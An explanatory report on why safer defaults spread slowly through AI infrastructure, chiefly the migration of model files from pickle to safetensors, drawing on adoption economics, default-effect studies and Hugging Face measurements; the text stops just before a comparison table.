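# Why known-safer defaults spread slowly through AI infrastructure

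## What a safer default is, and the four migrations used as evidence

Software engineers often know of a safer way to do something years before most people use it, even when the safer way is free and works well. Ordinary users usually keep the default, which is the setting, format or tool they get without choosing, so a safer default protects them without any action on their part. Defaults matter a lot in artificial intelligence because developers build so much on each other's work. A company may take a model from one organisation and the library that opens it from another, and a risky default in either reaches people who never picked it.

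The way developers store trained models shows how slow the change can be. A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, and developers share models by uploading files of weights to sites such as Hugging Face, the largest public collection. Many of those files use pickle, the built-in format for saving data in the programming language Python, and a pickle file can run code on the computer that opens it. Security researchers have publicized the danger since 2011. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a free format that stores only numbers and their labels, so a file contains nothing to run. Yet *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still held pickle files in March 2025.

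Ignorance probably explains this better than the quality of safetensors, which does not look like a poor product. EleutherAI, a research group that backed the format, observed that computer security specialists knew pickle's weakness well while the wider machine-learning community did not. According to its post *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, files loaded around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, and one short command installed the library. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the library and found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. The 45% is also not a count of people who refused to switch, since publishers often keep a pickle file beside the safetensors copy for older software. By April 2026 safetensors was the default format for distributing models on the site, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch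 Foundation* (2026), although many of the old files evidently remained available.

### Terms for describing a switch

A *default* is what a tool does when its user specifies nothing. PyTorch, the main library for building AI models, has a function called `torch.load` that opens saved models. According to PyTorch's documentation, this function has used weights-only loading by default since version 2.6. In this restricted mode, it runs a function from a pickle file only if that function is on an approved list.

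Before version 2.6 that protection was *opt-in*, meaning that users had to turn it on by adding `weights_only=True` to their code. It is now *opt-out*, meaning that it stays on unless a user writes `weights_only=False`, so it now also protects users who never read the documentation.

A *breaking change* is an update that makes working code fail until someone edits it. PyTorch's release announcement describes the new loading default as one. The PyTorch maintainer mikaylagawarecki warned in *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice on the developers' forum, that files containing a whole saved model object, rather than just its weights, would now fail to load unless the user turned the protection off. Not every new default is a breaking change. When Hugging Face decided to install safetensors automatically alongside transformers, its library for running models, there was no obvious reason for existing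 code to fail.

*Migration cost* is everything an adopter takes on by switching, including labour, testing, lost features and the risk of breakage, and it can be high even when the software is free. Someone who moves a model from pickle to safetensors has to convert the file, check that the model still behaves as it did, and find another place for anything in the file that is not a number. Some publishers do use pickle for such data. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of recent models whose publishers had added a pickle file just to record the training settings.

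The *installed base* is the files, code or sites already in use, as opposed to new ones. It includes every pickle file uploaded before safetensors existed, as well as old copies of programs. EleutherAI explained that transformers would begin saving models as safetensors only after some months, once enough users had software that could read them. If the switch had come earlier, people with older versions could not have opened the new files.

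*Upstream* developers publish a tool or library, and *downstream* developers build on it. PyTorch is upstream of flair, a library for analysing text, and flair is upstream of anyone who loads a flair model. Flair's models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's approved list, so flair's maintainers turned off weights-only loading inside their own loading function. People who use flair therefore get unrestricted loading without having opted out of the safer default themselves. A safer upstream default protects people only if every developer between them and the upstream library leaves it on.

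### Four migrations

**Pickle to safetensors.** A pickle file is a small program for rebuilding saved data, and some of its instructions can fetch any Python function by name and call it. An attacker can use this to run system commands and take over the computer of whoever opens the file. Researchers have found uploads on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give an outsider remote control. A safetensors file contains only a short header describing the data, followed by the raw numbers. The format has been available since September 2022. Model publishers and the maintainers of the libraries that save and load models had to make the switch.

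**C and C++ to memory-safe languages.** C and C++ rely on the programmer to keep every read and write within the memory the program has reserved. A mistake can let the program read past the end of a block of data or keep using memory it has already released. Attackers exploit such mistakes to read secrets or run their own code. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors, some through checks before the program runs and others through checks while it runs. Java appeared in 1995, Go in 2009 and the first stable version of Rust in 2015. The safetensors library is written in Rust, which is partly a case of one migration helping another. Owners of existing code had to act, as did anyone choosing a language for a new project.

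**HTTP to HTTPS.** HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, sends them as readable text, so anyone who controls a point along the route, such as a café's wireless network, can read or alter the traffic. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single unprotected request can let an attacker insert malicious content, often without the user noticing. HTTPS, which the browser company Netscape introduced in 1994, encrypts the connection and uses a certificate to check that the server belongs to the site in the address bar. To adopt it, site operators had to obtain certificates and reconfigure their servers. They could not complete the move alone, because a typical page also loads material from other companies' servers.

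**AngularJS to React.** AngularJS, released by Google in 2010, and React, released by Facebook in 2013, are frameworks, or ready-made code for building interactive web pages. AngularJS pages use templates containing expressions that the browser evaluates. If a site pastes a visitor's comment into a template, an attacker can submit an expression instead, and it will run in the browser of everyone who views the page. This is a form of cross-site scripting. *Security*, AngularJS's own guide, warns that it can happen in every version. By default, React turns any value that a developer embeds in a page into harmless text before displaying it. AngularJS also has some protection, which narrows the difference. It refuses to display a user's HTML until something has cleaned it or marked it as safe. To migrate, each team that owned an AngularJS application had to change its own code.

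Developers' preferences and a broken upgrade path drove this migration more than safety did. In October 2014 the Angular team presented a second version that dropped several of the framework's central concepts and, as InfoQ's *AngularJS 2.0 Details Emerge* (2014) reported, offered no migration path to it. The team announced a gradual path the following March, after what InfoQ (2015) described as an uproar. By then a team using AngularJS could reasonably conclude that it faced a rewrite whether it stayed with Angular or left, which gave it a reason to consider other frameworks.

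Limited survey evidence supports the same conclusion. Ferreira (2023), in *Assisting JavaScript Front-End Developers in Maintaining and Evolving React-Based Applications*, asked developers of popular projects why they had chosen their framework and got 49 replies. Respondents mentioned popularity 19 times and ease of learning 17 times. As drawbacks of Angular, they mentioned incompatibility between versions seven times and security once. Few respondents had moved from AngularJS to React, so the replies are evidence about how developers choose frameworks in general. Still, the AngularJS case is much better evidence of how migrations work than of how much safety influences developers' choices.

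### Four levers

Someone who wants a migration to go faster can pull on four things.

The gentlest approach is to make migration easier, though someone still has to decide to switch. Upstream developers can write a converter, or let the old and new technologies run side by side so adopters can migrate a piece at a time. The Angular team eventually did this with ngUpgrade, a library that runs AngularJS and its successor in the same application. *Finding a Path Forward with AngularJS* (Thompson, 2021) recommended ngUpgrade to teams as support for AngularJS neared its end.

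Changing the default removes the need for that decision and puts the work on people who want the old behaviour, who are usually fewer and know why they want it. But a new default for saving files doesn't change files people have already saved.

A breaking change reaches the installed base because it stops the old way from working. Adopters may respond by editing their code, but they may also switch the protection off, delay the update, or move to a rival product. PyTorch's new loading default was also a breaking change, and the flair maintainers' response shows this risk.

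The last lever is a *mandate*, a requirement set by a government, a customer or a gatekeeper, with a consequence for ignoring it. Browsers are gatekeepers. In October 2026 DeBlasio and colleagues announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission, by default, before it makes an unencrypted connection. This is a new default for users, but it works more like a mandate for operators of sites without HTTPS, since visitors may leave when they see the prompt.

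### What counts as slow

Whether a migration counts as slow depends on the date it is measured from. Pickle's dangers were public for eleven years before safetensors came out, and it would be unfair to blame model publishers for that delay. A better starting point is the date when the people who had to switch could get a replacement that did the job. That date can be hard to settle. Java was memory-safe in 1995, but it manages memory automatically while a program runs, which makes it a poor fit for the core of an operating system. For that kind of code, a fairer starting point is 2015, when Rust had its first stable release.

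The other thing to settle is how fast the old technology would have faded if nobody had pushed. Suppose that everything new uses the safer technology from the first day and that nobody converts anything old. If people retire a fraction *r* of the old stock each year while the total in use grows by a fraction *g*, the old technology's share after *n* years is

((1 − *r*) / (1 + *g*))ⁿ

If a fifth of the old stock is retired each year and the total doesn't grow, about half of what is in use after three years is still old, even if nobody resists the change. If the total doubles every year instead, the old share falls to about 6% in that time. A migration can only go faster than this if people convert old material or scrap it early. It goes slower when people are still making new things with the old technology.

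Model files have been slower to move to safer formats. Kellas and colleagues counted 2,296 popular repositories in their first measurement, in 2023, and 16,661 in March 2025. If every repository added after the first count had used only safer formats, at most 14% of the March 2025 total could have contained pickle files, even if all the original repositories had kept theirs. The actual share was 45%. The comparison is rough, because a repository enters the count when it becomes popular, which may be long after it was created. It also treats a model with a leftover pickle copy beside a safetensors file the same as one that exists only in pickle. But the gap is large enough to suggest that old files alone don't explain why pickle persists.

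## Estimating whether adopters will switch without pressure

Even publishers who know the danger of pickle may find that switching doesn't pay. A rough estimate of what one adopter would gain and spend shows who will move unprompted and who will need help or a push. An adopter who weighs up the choice will switch when

*B* + Δ*L* + *P* > *C*

*B* is the private benefit, anything useful the new technology brings apart from safety, such as the faster loading of safetensors. Δ*L* is the reduction in the adopter's own expected loss, which equals the fall in the probability of a successful attack times the loss a successful attack would cause that adopter. *P* is outside pressure, such as a fine the adopter avoids by switching, and *C* is the migration cost.

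The table applies this to a small research team with a few dozen pickle files and to a model hub, a site that hosts models for many publishers. The figures are hypothetical and cover two years.

| | Research team | Model hub |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | $300 (5 hours saved at $60 an hour) | $20,000 (fewer support requests) |
| Reduction in own expected loss | $100 (0.2% lower risk of losing $50,000) | $200,000 (2% lower risk of losing $10 million) |
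| Outside pressure | $0 | $50,000 (customers who would otherwise leave) |
| Total gain | $400 | $270,000 |
| Migration cost | $1,200 (20 hours of work) | $150,000 |
| Decision | Stays with pickle | Switches |

The hub would switch even without the pressure, because it can write a single converter that handles every file on the site and it has a reputation to lose. On these numbers, switching would cost the team three times what it gained, so its decision not to switch isn't careless. A tool that cut the work from 20 hours to six would lower the cost to $360, and the team would then switch too.

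The reduction in risk is the least certain number in this estimate. Few teams could say whether switching would lower their risk by closer to 0.2%, as assumed here, or 2%. At 2%, the team's total gain would be $1,300 and it should switch at once.

### Why the private sum comes out too low

Most of the harm from an unsafe file may fall on people other than its publisher. Suppose 300 outsiders download the team's models, and switching would cut each outsider's expected losses by $10. The switch would then be worth $3,400 in total, well above its cost, but the team counts only its own $400. The other $3,000 is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one making the choice.

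*The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by the computer scientists Anderson and Moore, argued that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design. In their main example, American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card payment unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously became careless. Anderson and Moore also cited the economist Hal Varian's explanation of weak demand for antivirus software around 2000. Viruses of the time typically used the infected computer to attack some company's website, and a consumer might pay $20 to protect their own hard disk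 but not to protect Microsoft.

Buyers also can't reward a safer product if they can't tell that it's safer. Anderson and Moore compared the software market to a used-car market in which only the sellers know which cars are bad. Buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't check, so the owners of good cars withdraw and mostly bad cars remain. This problem probably matters less for model files, whose format anyone can tell from the file name, than for programs, because customers rarely know what language a program is written in.

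Prevented attacks are also invisible. If the team's risk over two years is 0.2%, then 998 of every 1,000 such teams will keep using pickle and see nothing go wrong. Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas spread, observed in *Diffusion of Innovations* that even ideas with obvious advantages often take many years to catch on. University of Wisconsin Extension gives a list of what helps them, drawn largely from Rogers's work:

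- a relative advantage over what people already use
- compatibility with their existing values and practices
- simplicity
- the chance to try the innovation before committing to it
- results that people can observe

Safety measures do badly on the last of these. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, a paper about preventing addiction, Rogers (2002) attributed the slow spread of preventive measures partly to delayed rewards, because people must act now to avoid something unwanted later. Safetensors seems to do better on the rest of the list, as a publisher can try it on a single file first.

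Waiting often costs little, too. A team that will use its models for eight years and gain $200 a year by switching would come out ahead even if switching cost $1,200. But if other people's bug reports and instructions will bring that cost down to $800 by next year, the team loses $200 by waiting and saves $400, so it does better to wait. It may face the same choice a year later, and if every team waits, nobody produces the bug reports and instructions that would lower the cost.

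### Measures that pay only once others have adopted them

Some safety measures are worth little to the first person who uses them. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models this problem. Each user *i* has a fixed cost of adoption *cᵢ* and receives a benefit *bᵢ*(*A*) that depends on *A*, the set of people who have adopted. The benefit never falls when someone else adopts. Users can see who has adopted, can switch instantly and face no penalty for adopting late, so each waits until the benefit exceeds the cost.

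A group will therefore adopt without help only if its members can join in an order where each one gains by joining. In symbols, *bᵢ*(*Aᵢ*) > *cᵢ* for every *i*, where *Aᵢ* contains user *i* and everyone earlier in the order. If nobody gains by going first, nobody adopts, even when the whole group would be better off adopting together. Ozment and Schechter called this the bootstrapping problem.

The model is easier to use if all users have the same cost *c* and a benefit *B*(*x*) that depends only on *x*, the fraction who have adopted. The *tipping point* is the fraction at which *B*(*x*) rises above *c*. From there adoption continues by itself.

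Suppose 100 organisations exchange model files and each could start signing them digitally, which lets a recipient check who made a file. Signing costs an organisation $300 and brings it $10 for every other organisation that signs.

- The first to sign pays $300 and gets nothing.
- With 30 signers already, a newcomer gets $300 and only breaks even.
- With 31, a newcomer gets $310, so it joins, and each later one gains more.
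- If all 100 sign, each gets $990 and is $690 better off.

The tipping point is 31 organisations. Below it everyone stays out, although universal signing would leave the group $69,000 better off.

This example assumes that every new adopter adds the same benefit. Ozment and Schechter preferred a curve with diminishing returns, *B*(*x*) = ln(1 + *Qx*), where *Q* sets the benefit at full adoption. With the same cost and full-adoption benefit, that curve puts the tipping point earlier, because the first adopters add the most. Ozment and Schechter drew their curves to illustrate the argument and did not fit them to data, so the model is better for identifying what kind of obstacle a migration faces than for predicting when it will happen.

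Signatures give users little protection unless they reject unsigned files, since an attacker can simply leave the signature off. But rejecting those files means losing every honest publisher who hasn't started signing. If each lost publisher costs $5, the tipping point in the example rises from 31 to 54. Refusing to open pickle files has a similar drawback while some useful models exist only in that format, though the drawback shrinks as more publishers switch.

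Ozment and Schechter described six ways to get adoption past the tipping point. A government can require everyone to adopt a measure, or just enough users to reach the tipping point. Developers can bundle the measure with something early adopters want, or design it to be useful within a single organisation. Groups can agree to adopt it together, or someone can subsidise adoption.

In the example, cutting the cost to $100 lowers the tipping point to 11 organisations but doesn't remove it, because the first signer still gets nothing. Adding a feature worth $310 to each signer does remove it. So does having one company run 40 of the 100 organisations, since each of them gets $390 from the other 39, and once all 40 have signed, the remaining 60 have reason to follow.

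The history of real protocols fits the model reasonably well. SSH, a secure way to control a computer remotely, spread easily because it worked much like the commands it replaced and a company got nearly all the benefit by adopting it internally. HTTPS spread less easily. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, but in 2006 there were still fewer than 300,000 certificates, compared with 40 million registered .com names. A certificate then cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and free ones were still years away. The card companies' mandate covered merchants but did not push adoption among other sites past the tipping point.

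Adoption for internal benefits doesn't always lead to wider use, though. Anderson and Moore considered IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic in general, the same kind of success as SSH. Ozment and Schechter were less impressed, because companies used it mainly for their own private networks and this had done little to encourage its use elsewhere.

Economists disagree about how often thresholds block a better technology. As Ozment and Schechter recounted, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that identical firms with full information about one another would always move to a better standard, because each could foresee that the others would follow. On that view, firms fail to switch because they don't know one another's intentions, and a public commitment from a few large firms might be enough to get them to switch. The bootstrapping model gives less reason for optimism because it assumes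 that users respond only to what others have already done.

Low early adoption is hard to interpret. Anderson and Moore noted that technologies of this kind typically follow an S-shaped curve, in which adoption is slow until it reaches a critical mass and rapid afterwards. For years, a migration that will eventually speed up can look the same as one that is permanently stuck.

### Why defaults change behaviour

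The inequality describes an adopter who does the calculation, but many people never do it and keep the default. They keep it partly because changing it takes effort and partly because they read it as advice from whoever set it. Often they don't notice that they have a choice.

In the best-known experiment on defaults, researchers at Columbia University in 2003 asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and choosing whether to be an organ donor. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of the gap.

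Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the experiment with a much larger sample of 1,920 participants and found a gap of 11 percentage points, down from 40 in the original. In the repeat, 62.5% of those who had to opt in agreed to donate, against 73.5% of those who had to opt out. They also repeated a classic experiment on agreeing to receive notices about health surveys and found no overall default effect (61.1% agreed under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out). Wording mattered far more in that experiment, with about 92% agreeing when the choice read "Notify me" and 29% when it read "Do NOT notify me".

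In both experiments, people gave quick answers with little at stake. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, studied real decisions by low-income members of Medicare Part D, the American public programme for prescription drug insurance. If they did nothing, some members would stay in their current plan and others would move to a randomly chosen one, depending on which side of a price limit their plan fell. The researchers compared members whose plans were just on either side of that limit and found that changing the default raised switching from almost zero to 97%.

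The random assignment also let Brot-Goldberg and colleagues test why people stayed with the default. If the effort of switching were the main reason, people given a plan that didn't cover their medicines should have opted out much more often, because they had more to gain. They were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose for themselves than people given the best-fitting plans. Fewer than 10% opted out even in groups whose use of medicines fell by almost 30%. The researchers concluded that people's attention varied for reasons unrelated to what was at stake.

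Evidence from pension savings suggests that a default's initial effect may not last. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine American firms that had automatically enrolled new employees in a savings plan, automatically raised their contributions, or both. Earlier methods implied that these defaults increased saving by 2.6% of income, but accounting for job changes, withdrawals and actual opt-outs reduced the estimate to 0.6%. In a larger group of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, compared with about 85% in earlier work. Employees without the default also caught up over time, so the default partly brought forward a choice that many people would have made anyway. A chart in the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation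 among workers who had to opt in rising from about 25% after one month to 80% after 20 months.

Defaults appear to have a fairly large effect on average in published research, but the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Columbia Business School summarised 58 studies in which defaults moved choices by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) notes that real differences between studies accounted for 98% of the variation in that analysis, and that many of the studies found no effect or a negative one.

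Researchers are also more likely to publish their successes than their failures. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this across nudges, a broader set of techniques for steering choices, and found an average effect close to zero. They found the evidence undecided for the group of nudges that includes defaults. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), one of whom had helped run the original organ-donation experiment, were similarly doubtful in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) replied that an average near zero can hide many real effects, and estimated that 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

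None of these studies looked at software engineers, who notice within minutes when a new default stops their program from working, while a pension saver may never notice an unsuitable default. Inattention should therefore make a safer default very effective when users can't see any change, but much less effective when it breaks something.

### Predictors of speed

Four migrations can't show how much each influence matters, because they differ in too many ways at once. They can still show that a prediction is wrong. If the reasoning about incentives and defaults is right, a migration should go faster when:

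1. Adopters quickly notice a gain other than safety. A migration that spread fast with neither such a gain nor outside pressure would count against this.
2. Switching takes each adopter little work. Adoption should pick up soon after someone releases a good converter.
3. Adopters can move one file, page or component at a time while the old and new technologies work together.
4. The people who pay for the switch are the ones an attack would hurt.
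5. The first adopter benefits without waiting for anyone else. Where that isn't so, adoption should stay low for a long time and then climb steeply.
6. A few upstream developers can make the change on behalf of many users.
7. The safer option becomes the default without breaking working code. New material should then move quickly and old material hardly at all. If the default does break code, many downstream developers should turn it off.
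8. Someone with power over adopters attaches a consequence to staying put. Adoption should then bunch around the date when the consequence takes effect.

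## Converting existing files: pickle to safetensors

By most of those predictors, safetensors should have spread quickly. Its files load faster, publishers can switch one model at a time, and a free tool has been converting files since November 2022. Publishers did adopt it for most new models. Many older models gained a safetensors copy, but their publishers nearly always kept the pickle file too.

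### How a pickle file runs code

When Python loads a pickle file, it follows the file's instructions in order and keeps a stack of values that each instruction can add to or take from. Most instructions are harmless, such as putting a number on the stack or gathering the top few values into a list. At the end, Python returns the value on top, which should be the saved object.

Pickle files are dangerous because they can combine two kinds of instruction. The first takes a name, finds the Python function with that name and puts it on the stack. The second takes a function and some values off the stack, calls the function with those values and puts the result back. Legitimate files need both. For example, a model's weights come in grids of numbers called tensors, and a file may name the function that rebuilds a tensor from raw data. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can name.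 If a file names one that passes commands to the operating system, Python calls that too, with all the permissions of the person who opened the file. Python's documentation has long told people never to open pickle data from an untrusted source.

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, tried to plant a harmless instruction in each of 10,528 model files in formats that can carry code, about four-fifths of them based on pickle. They succeeded with 96%. In the pickle-based files, they placed the instruction before the original model, which could still load as usual, so a victim of a real attack might notice nothing. But they found only 14 malicious models among the 12,973 they checked from Hugging Face, and some of those looked like people trying out the technique, so a publisher could easily go years without encountering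 one.

An alternative to replacing the format is to block the dangerous functions, but this is hard to do well. A scanner that works from a list of forbidden functions misses any that its developers didn't think of, and Kellas and colleagues built two test files that got past leading scanners. Scanners also flag harmless files. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the scanner Hugging Face uses raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models, and users who see that many warnings may stop reading them. PyTorch's weights-only loading avoids the gaps left by a list of forbidden functions, but it also rejects some harmless models.

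### What a safetensors file holds

Safetensors avoids the problem by having no instructions at all. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the library's documentation, a file has three parts:

1. The first eight bytes hold a single number, the length of the header.
2. The header is a piece of JSON, a common text format for labelled data. It lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the positions where its data begin and end.
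3. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, one tensor after another.

Suppose a file holds two tensors, each with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns of four-byte numbers. Each tensor takes up 4,194,304 bytes. The header lists the first as running from position 0 to 4,194,304 and the second from there to 8,388,608. To load the second tensor, a program reads the header, jumps to the right position and copies the bytes, without looking up or calling any function named in the file.

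The loader also rejects headers over 100 megabytes, which could otherwise tie up the computer, and requires the tensors to fill the data section with no gaps or overlaps.

This layout also explains much of the speed. Because the header records where everything is, a program can load one part of a model without reading the rest, which helps when developers split a large model across several processors. The time to load BLOOM, a large open language model, onto eight graphics processors fell from ten minutes to 45 seconds, a difference that anyone working on the model would notice many times a day.

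Unlike a pickle file, a safetensors file can't store a model's architecture (the code that describes how its layers fit together) or custom objects that a researcher has defined. Its header can hold notes, but only as text.

### Why researchers liked pickle

Researchers had good reasons to choose pickle. Made of Bugs' *What's with ML software and pickles?*, an essay by a software engineer who moved into machine learning, describes a researcher testing a new model design. She needs to send the model to a cluster of computers, save snapshots in case a machine fails, and reload the results later. Pickle lets her do all of this with almost no extra work because it saves the whole object, including any parts she has just invented.

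With most formats other than pickle, a researcher would first have to decide how to describe the model in a file. Most of her experiments will fail, so most of that effort would be wasted. Pickle files often stop loading when someone changes the code that made them, but research code rarely lasts long enough for this to matter. The security risk is also small while the same few people write and open the files.

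The risk grew when people began publishing these files. PyTorch's standard function for saving models uses pickle, even though most published models need little more than labelled tensors. Pickle was convenient for researchers, but it put strangers who downloaded their models at risk. This is the same externality as in the earlier example of the small research team, and nobody decided to impose it.

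Machine-learning libraries never needed pickle, and Google's TensorFlow and JAX mostly used other formats. But Made of Bugs suggests that PyTorch became dominant because researchers found it easier to learn and modify. If so, they adopted pickle along with a library they had chosen for reasons that had little to do with file safety.

### The 2023 audit

Before making safetensors the default, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the image-model company Stability AI commissioned an outside review. Two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week reviewing the code in March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high severity.

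One of the medium-severity problems was that the library didn't check whether the tensors filled the whole file. An attacker could add data at the end and the file would still load, so a file could be valid in two formats at once. Two programs could then read it as two different models, and checking it with one program wouldn't show what the other would load. Hugging Face fixed this, and the rule against gaps now prevents it.

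Another problem was that the tool for converting PyTorch files had to open a pickle file before converting it, and opening the file could run any code it contained. The auditors couldn't settle on a severity for this. In February 2024 the security firm HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could use a malicious model to hijack Hugging Face's online converter. Any converter for an unsafe format has the same problem, so it is safer to run it somewhere an attack can do little damage.

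The auditors also recommended adding a signature and a version number to the format before more people adopted it, and eventually replacing JSON, which different programs can interpret differently. The published layout still uses JSON and has no signature at the start. People were already sharing safetensors files by 2023, less than a year after the format appeared, and a new layout would probably have left older software unable to read newer files.

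Two people did the audit in a week, so it can't rule out serious flaws. They rated the library's protection against memory errors as strong but its checking of untrusted data as weak, and they found too few tests with malicious input. Still, the three organisations could cite the audit when they asked everyone else to switch.

### What the automatic converter achieved

Hugging Face's converter takes the address of a model repository, makes a safetensors copy of the PyTorch weights and sends the owner a *pull request*, a proposed change that the owner can accept ("merge"), reject or ignore. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so owners may receive pull requests they didn't ask for.

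The best evidence on how well this worked comes from Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. From the nearly one million model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2024, they selected the 1,032 that were created before safetensors came out in September 2022, were changed during 2024, and held at least one model file. These older repositories still seemed to have active owners. The researchers then went through each repository's history and examined the contents of the model files to see which formats they used.

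Researchers found 418 commits, or recorded changes, that added safetensors files. Of these, 95.7% merged a proposal from the converter. Only about 18 were made any other way, so hardly any owners of older models converted their files by hand. The first additions appeared six days after the format's release, but they came from a developer who had worked on safetensors.

Of the repositories that converted, 394 (98.7%) kept their old PyTorch files. This implies that about 400 of the 1,032 repositories had converted, or roughly two in five after almost two years. The share is probably lower among older models in general. Merging a conversion proposal counts as a change to the repository, so an otherwise abandoned model would enter the sample just because its owner merged one in 2024.

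Casey and colleagues also collected 43,596 of the converter's proposals from across the site. Owners had merged only 13.9% of them, and 83.5% were still open. This is compatible with the 95.7% figure because the merged proposals still made up nearly all the conversions of older models. Hugging Face's own staff got 93% of their proposals merged.

The researchers took the open proposals as a sign that outside developers either didn't trust the tool or didn't want it. Some probably didn't, but inattention seems at least as likely, since owners may have moved on to other work. If 83.5% of proposals were open and 13.9% merged, owners had closed fewer than 3%, and people who object to a change usually reject it rather than leave it unanswered. Staff also had advantages besides trust, as they knew about the project and may have had permission to merge their own proposals. The merge rate rose from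 12.7% for proposals made in 2023 to 30.6% for those made in 2024, so owners may have become more willing as the format became familiar.

Only 27 proposals had comments from at least two people, so the evidence is limited, but the owners who engaged mainly worried about whether the converted model still worked. Some reported files that wouldn't load or models that performed worse, and one said that the converted file behaved like the original model rather than the customised version. Hugging Face's developers confirmed that the tool compared the two versions' outputs but not their internal calculations. These complaints don't prove that safetensors damages models, since a faulty conversion or a loading mistake could cause the same symptoms. But they do mean that merging took more work for careful owners, who had to test the model first.

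Some developers cared more about speed than safety. When one asked why anyone should use safetensors, another replied that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" and that the files loaded much faster in a popular image-generation program. A Hugging Face developer answered similar doubts elsewhere by explaining what an attacker could do with a pickle file. Across more than 400 posts and code discussions, the researchers found interest in both speed and safety, along with many questions about how to load and save the files.

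Keeping the old file made sense for each owner. Adding a safetensors copy breaks nothing, but deleting the pickle file breaks any software that still needs it, and the owner gets the complaints. Keeping the pickle file also does limited harm, because Hugging Face's transformers library loads the safetensors copy when both are present, as long as the user has safetensors installed. The risk remains for people who use other software or an old version, and for those who open the pickle file by hand. The two copies can also differ if the owner updates only one.

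The converter therefore gave many users a safe option without removing the unsafe one. Hugging Face could have sent owners a second proposal, to delete the pickle file once few people were downloading it. That would have addressed the fear of breaking other people's software, but not the problem of owners who ignore proposals.

### How much pickle remains

Two studies differ widely on how common pickle still is. Kellas and colleagues measured popular repositories at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. In the last measurement, 44.9% still used pickle (the 45% figure from the start of the report), and 21% had pickle as their only format. The 21% figure is more worrying because those users had no safe copy to choose. Pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

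Monthly downloads also rose, reaching 1.7 billion for repositories with both formats and more than 400 million for pickle-only repositories by the end. These totals overstate how much people relied on pickle, because they may have downloaded the safetensors file from repositories with both formats. Downloads also grew partly because the whole site was growing.

Qin and colleagues looked only at newer models, in 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads each. They found pickle in 929 of them, or 9.3%. Large organisations, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, were still publishing it, and the most popular model in the group had 7.2 million downloads a month.

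Most of the gap between 44.9% and 9.3% probably comes from what each study counted. Kellas and colleagues counted all popular repositories regardless of age, including many that predate safetensors, while Qin and colleagues counted new models. If publishers change their habits, the share falls first among new models and then slowly across all popular repositories.

The studies also detected pickle differently. Kellas and colleagues went by the ending of the file name, which is only a clue, since almost any kind of file can end in ".bin". Qin and colleagues started with a longer list of endings and found 10,125 suspect files. They counted 8,859 as pickle because Hugging Face's pickle scanner had returned a result for them. They checked nearly all of the remaining 1,266 themselves, for instance by trying to load them on an isolated system, and ruled out 580 that didn't need pickle.

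That check removed about 6% of the suspect files, far too few to explain a fivefold difference. File names may be less reliable for older models, but they would have to be wrong most of the time to account for it.

The choice of what to count also matters. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli found in March 2024 that 59% of model files in 4,023 popular repositories used unsafe formats. They counted files rather than repositories and classed some formats other than pickle as unsafe. Someone tracking a migration should use one measure throughout and report new and existing material separately.

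### How quickly the old stock turns over

The two findings can be combined to estimate how long pickle will linger. Let *d* be the fraction of popular repositories that newer ones replace each year. Then

next share = (1 − *d*) × old share + *d* × share among new items

Suppose *d* is 30%, a made-up figure, and 9.3% of each year's new repositories contain pickle. Starting from 44.9%, the share a year later is 0.7 × 44.9% + 0.3 × 9.3% = 34.2%. It falls to 26.7% after two years and 21.5% after three. The gap to 9.3% shrinks by 30% each year, so the share approaches 9.3% but never drops below it.

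This extends the formula from the start of the report, which assumed that nobody was making anything new with the old technology. If *r* is that formula's retirement rate and *g* is its growth rate, then *d* = 1 − (1 − *r*) / (1 + *g*). A retirement rate of 20% and a growth rate of 14% would give the 30% used here.

The real figure could be much higher. The number of popular repositories in Kellas and colleagues' measurements grew by a factor of about two and a half each year, and that growth alone would put *d* near 60%. But some of the newly popular repositories were old, and old repositories are more likely to contain pickle than new ones.

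The table compares four hypothetical cases, all starting from 44.9%.

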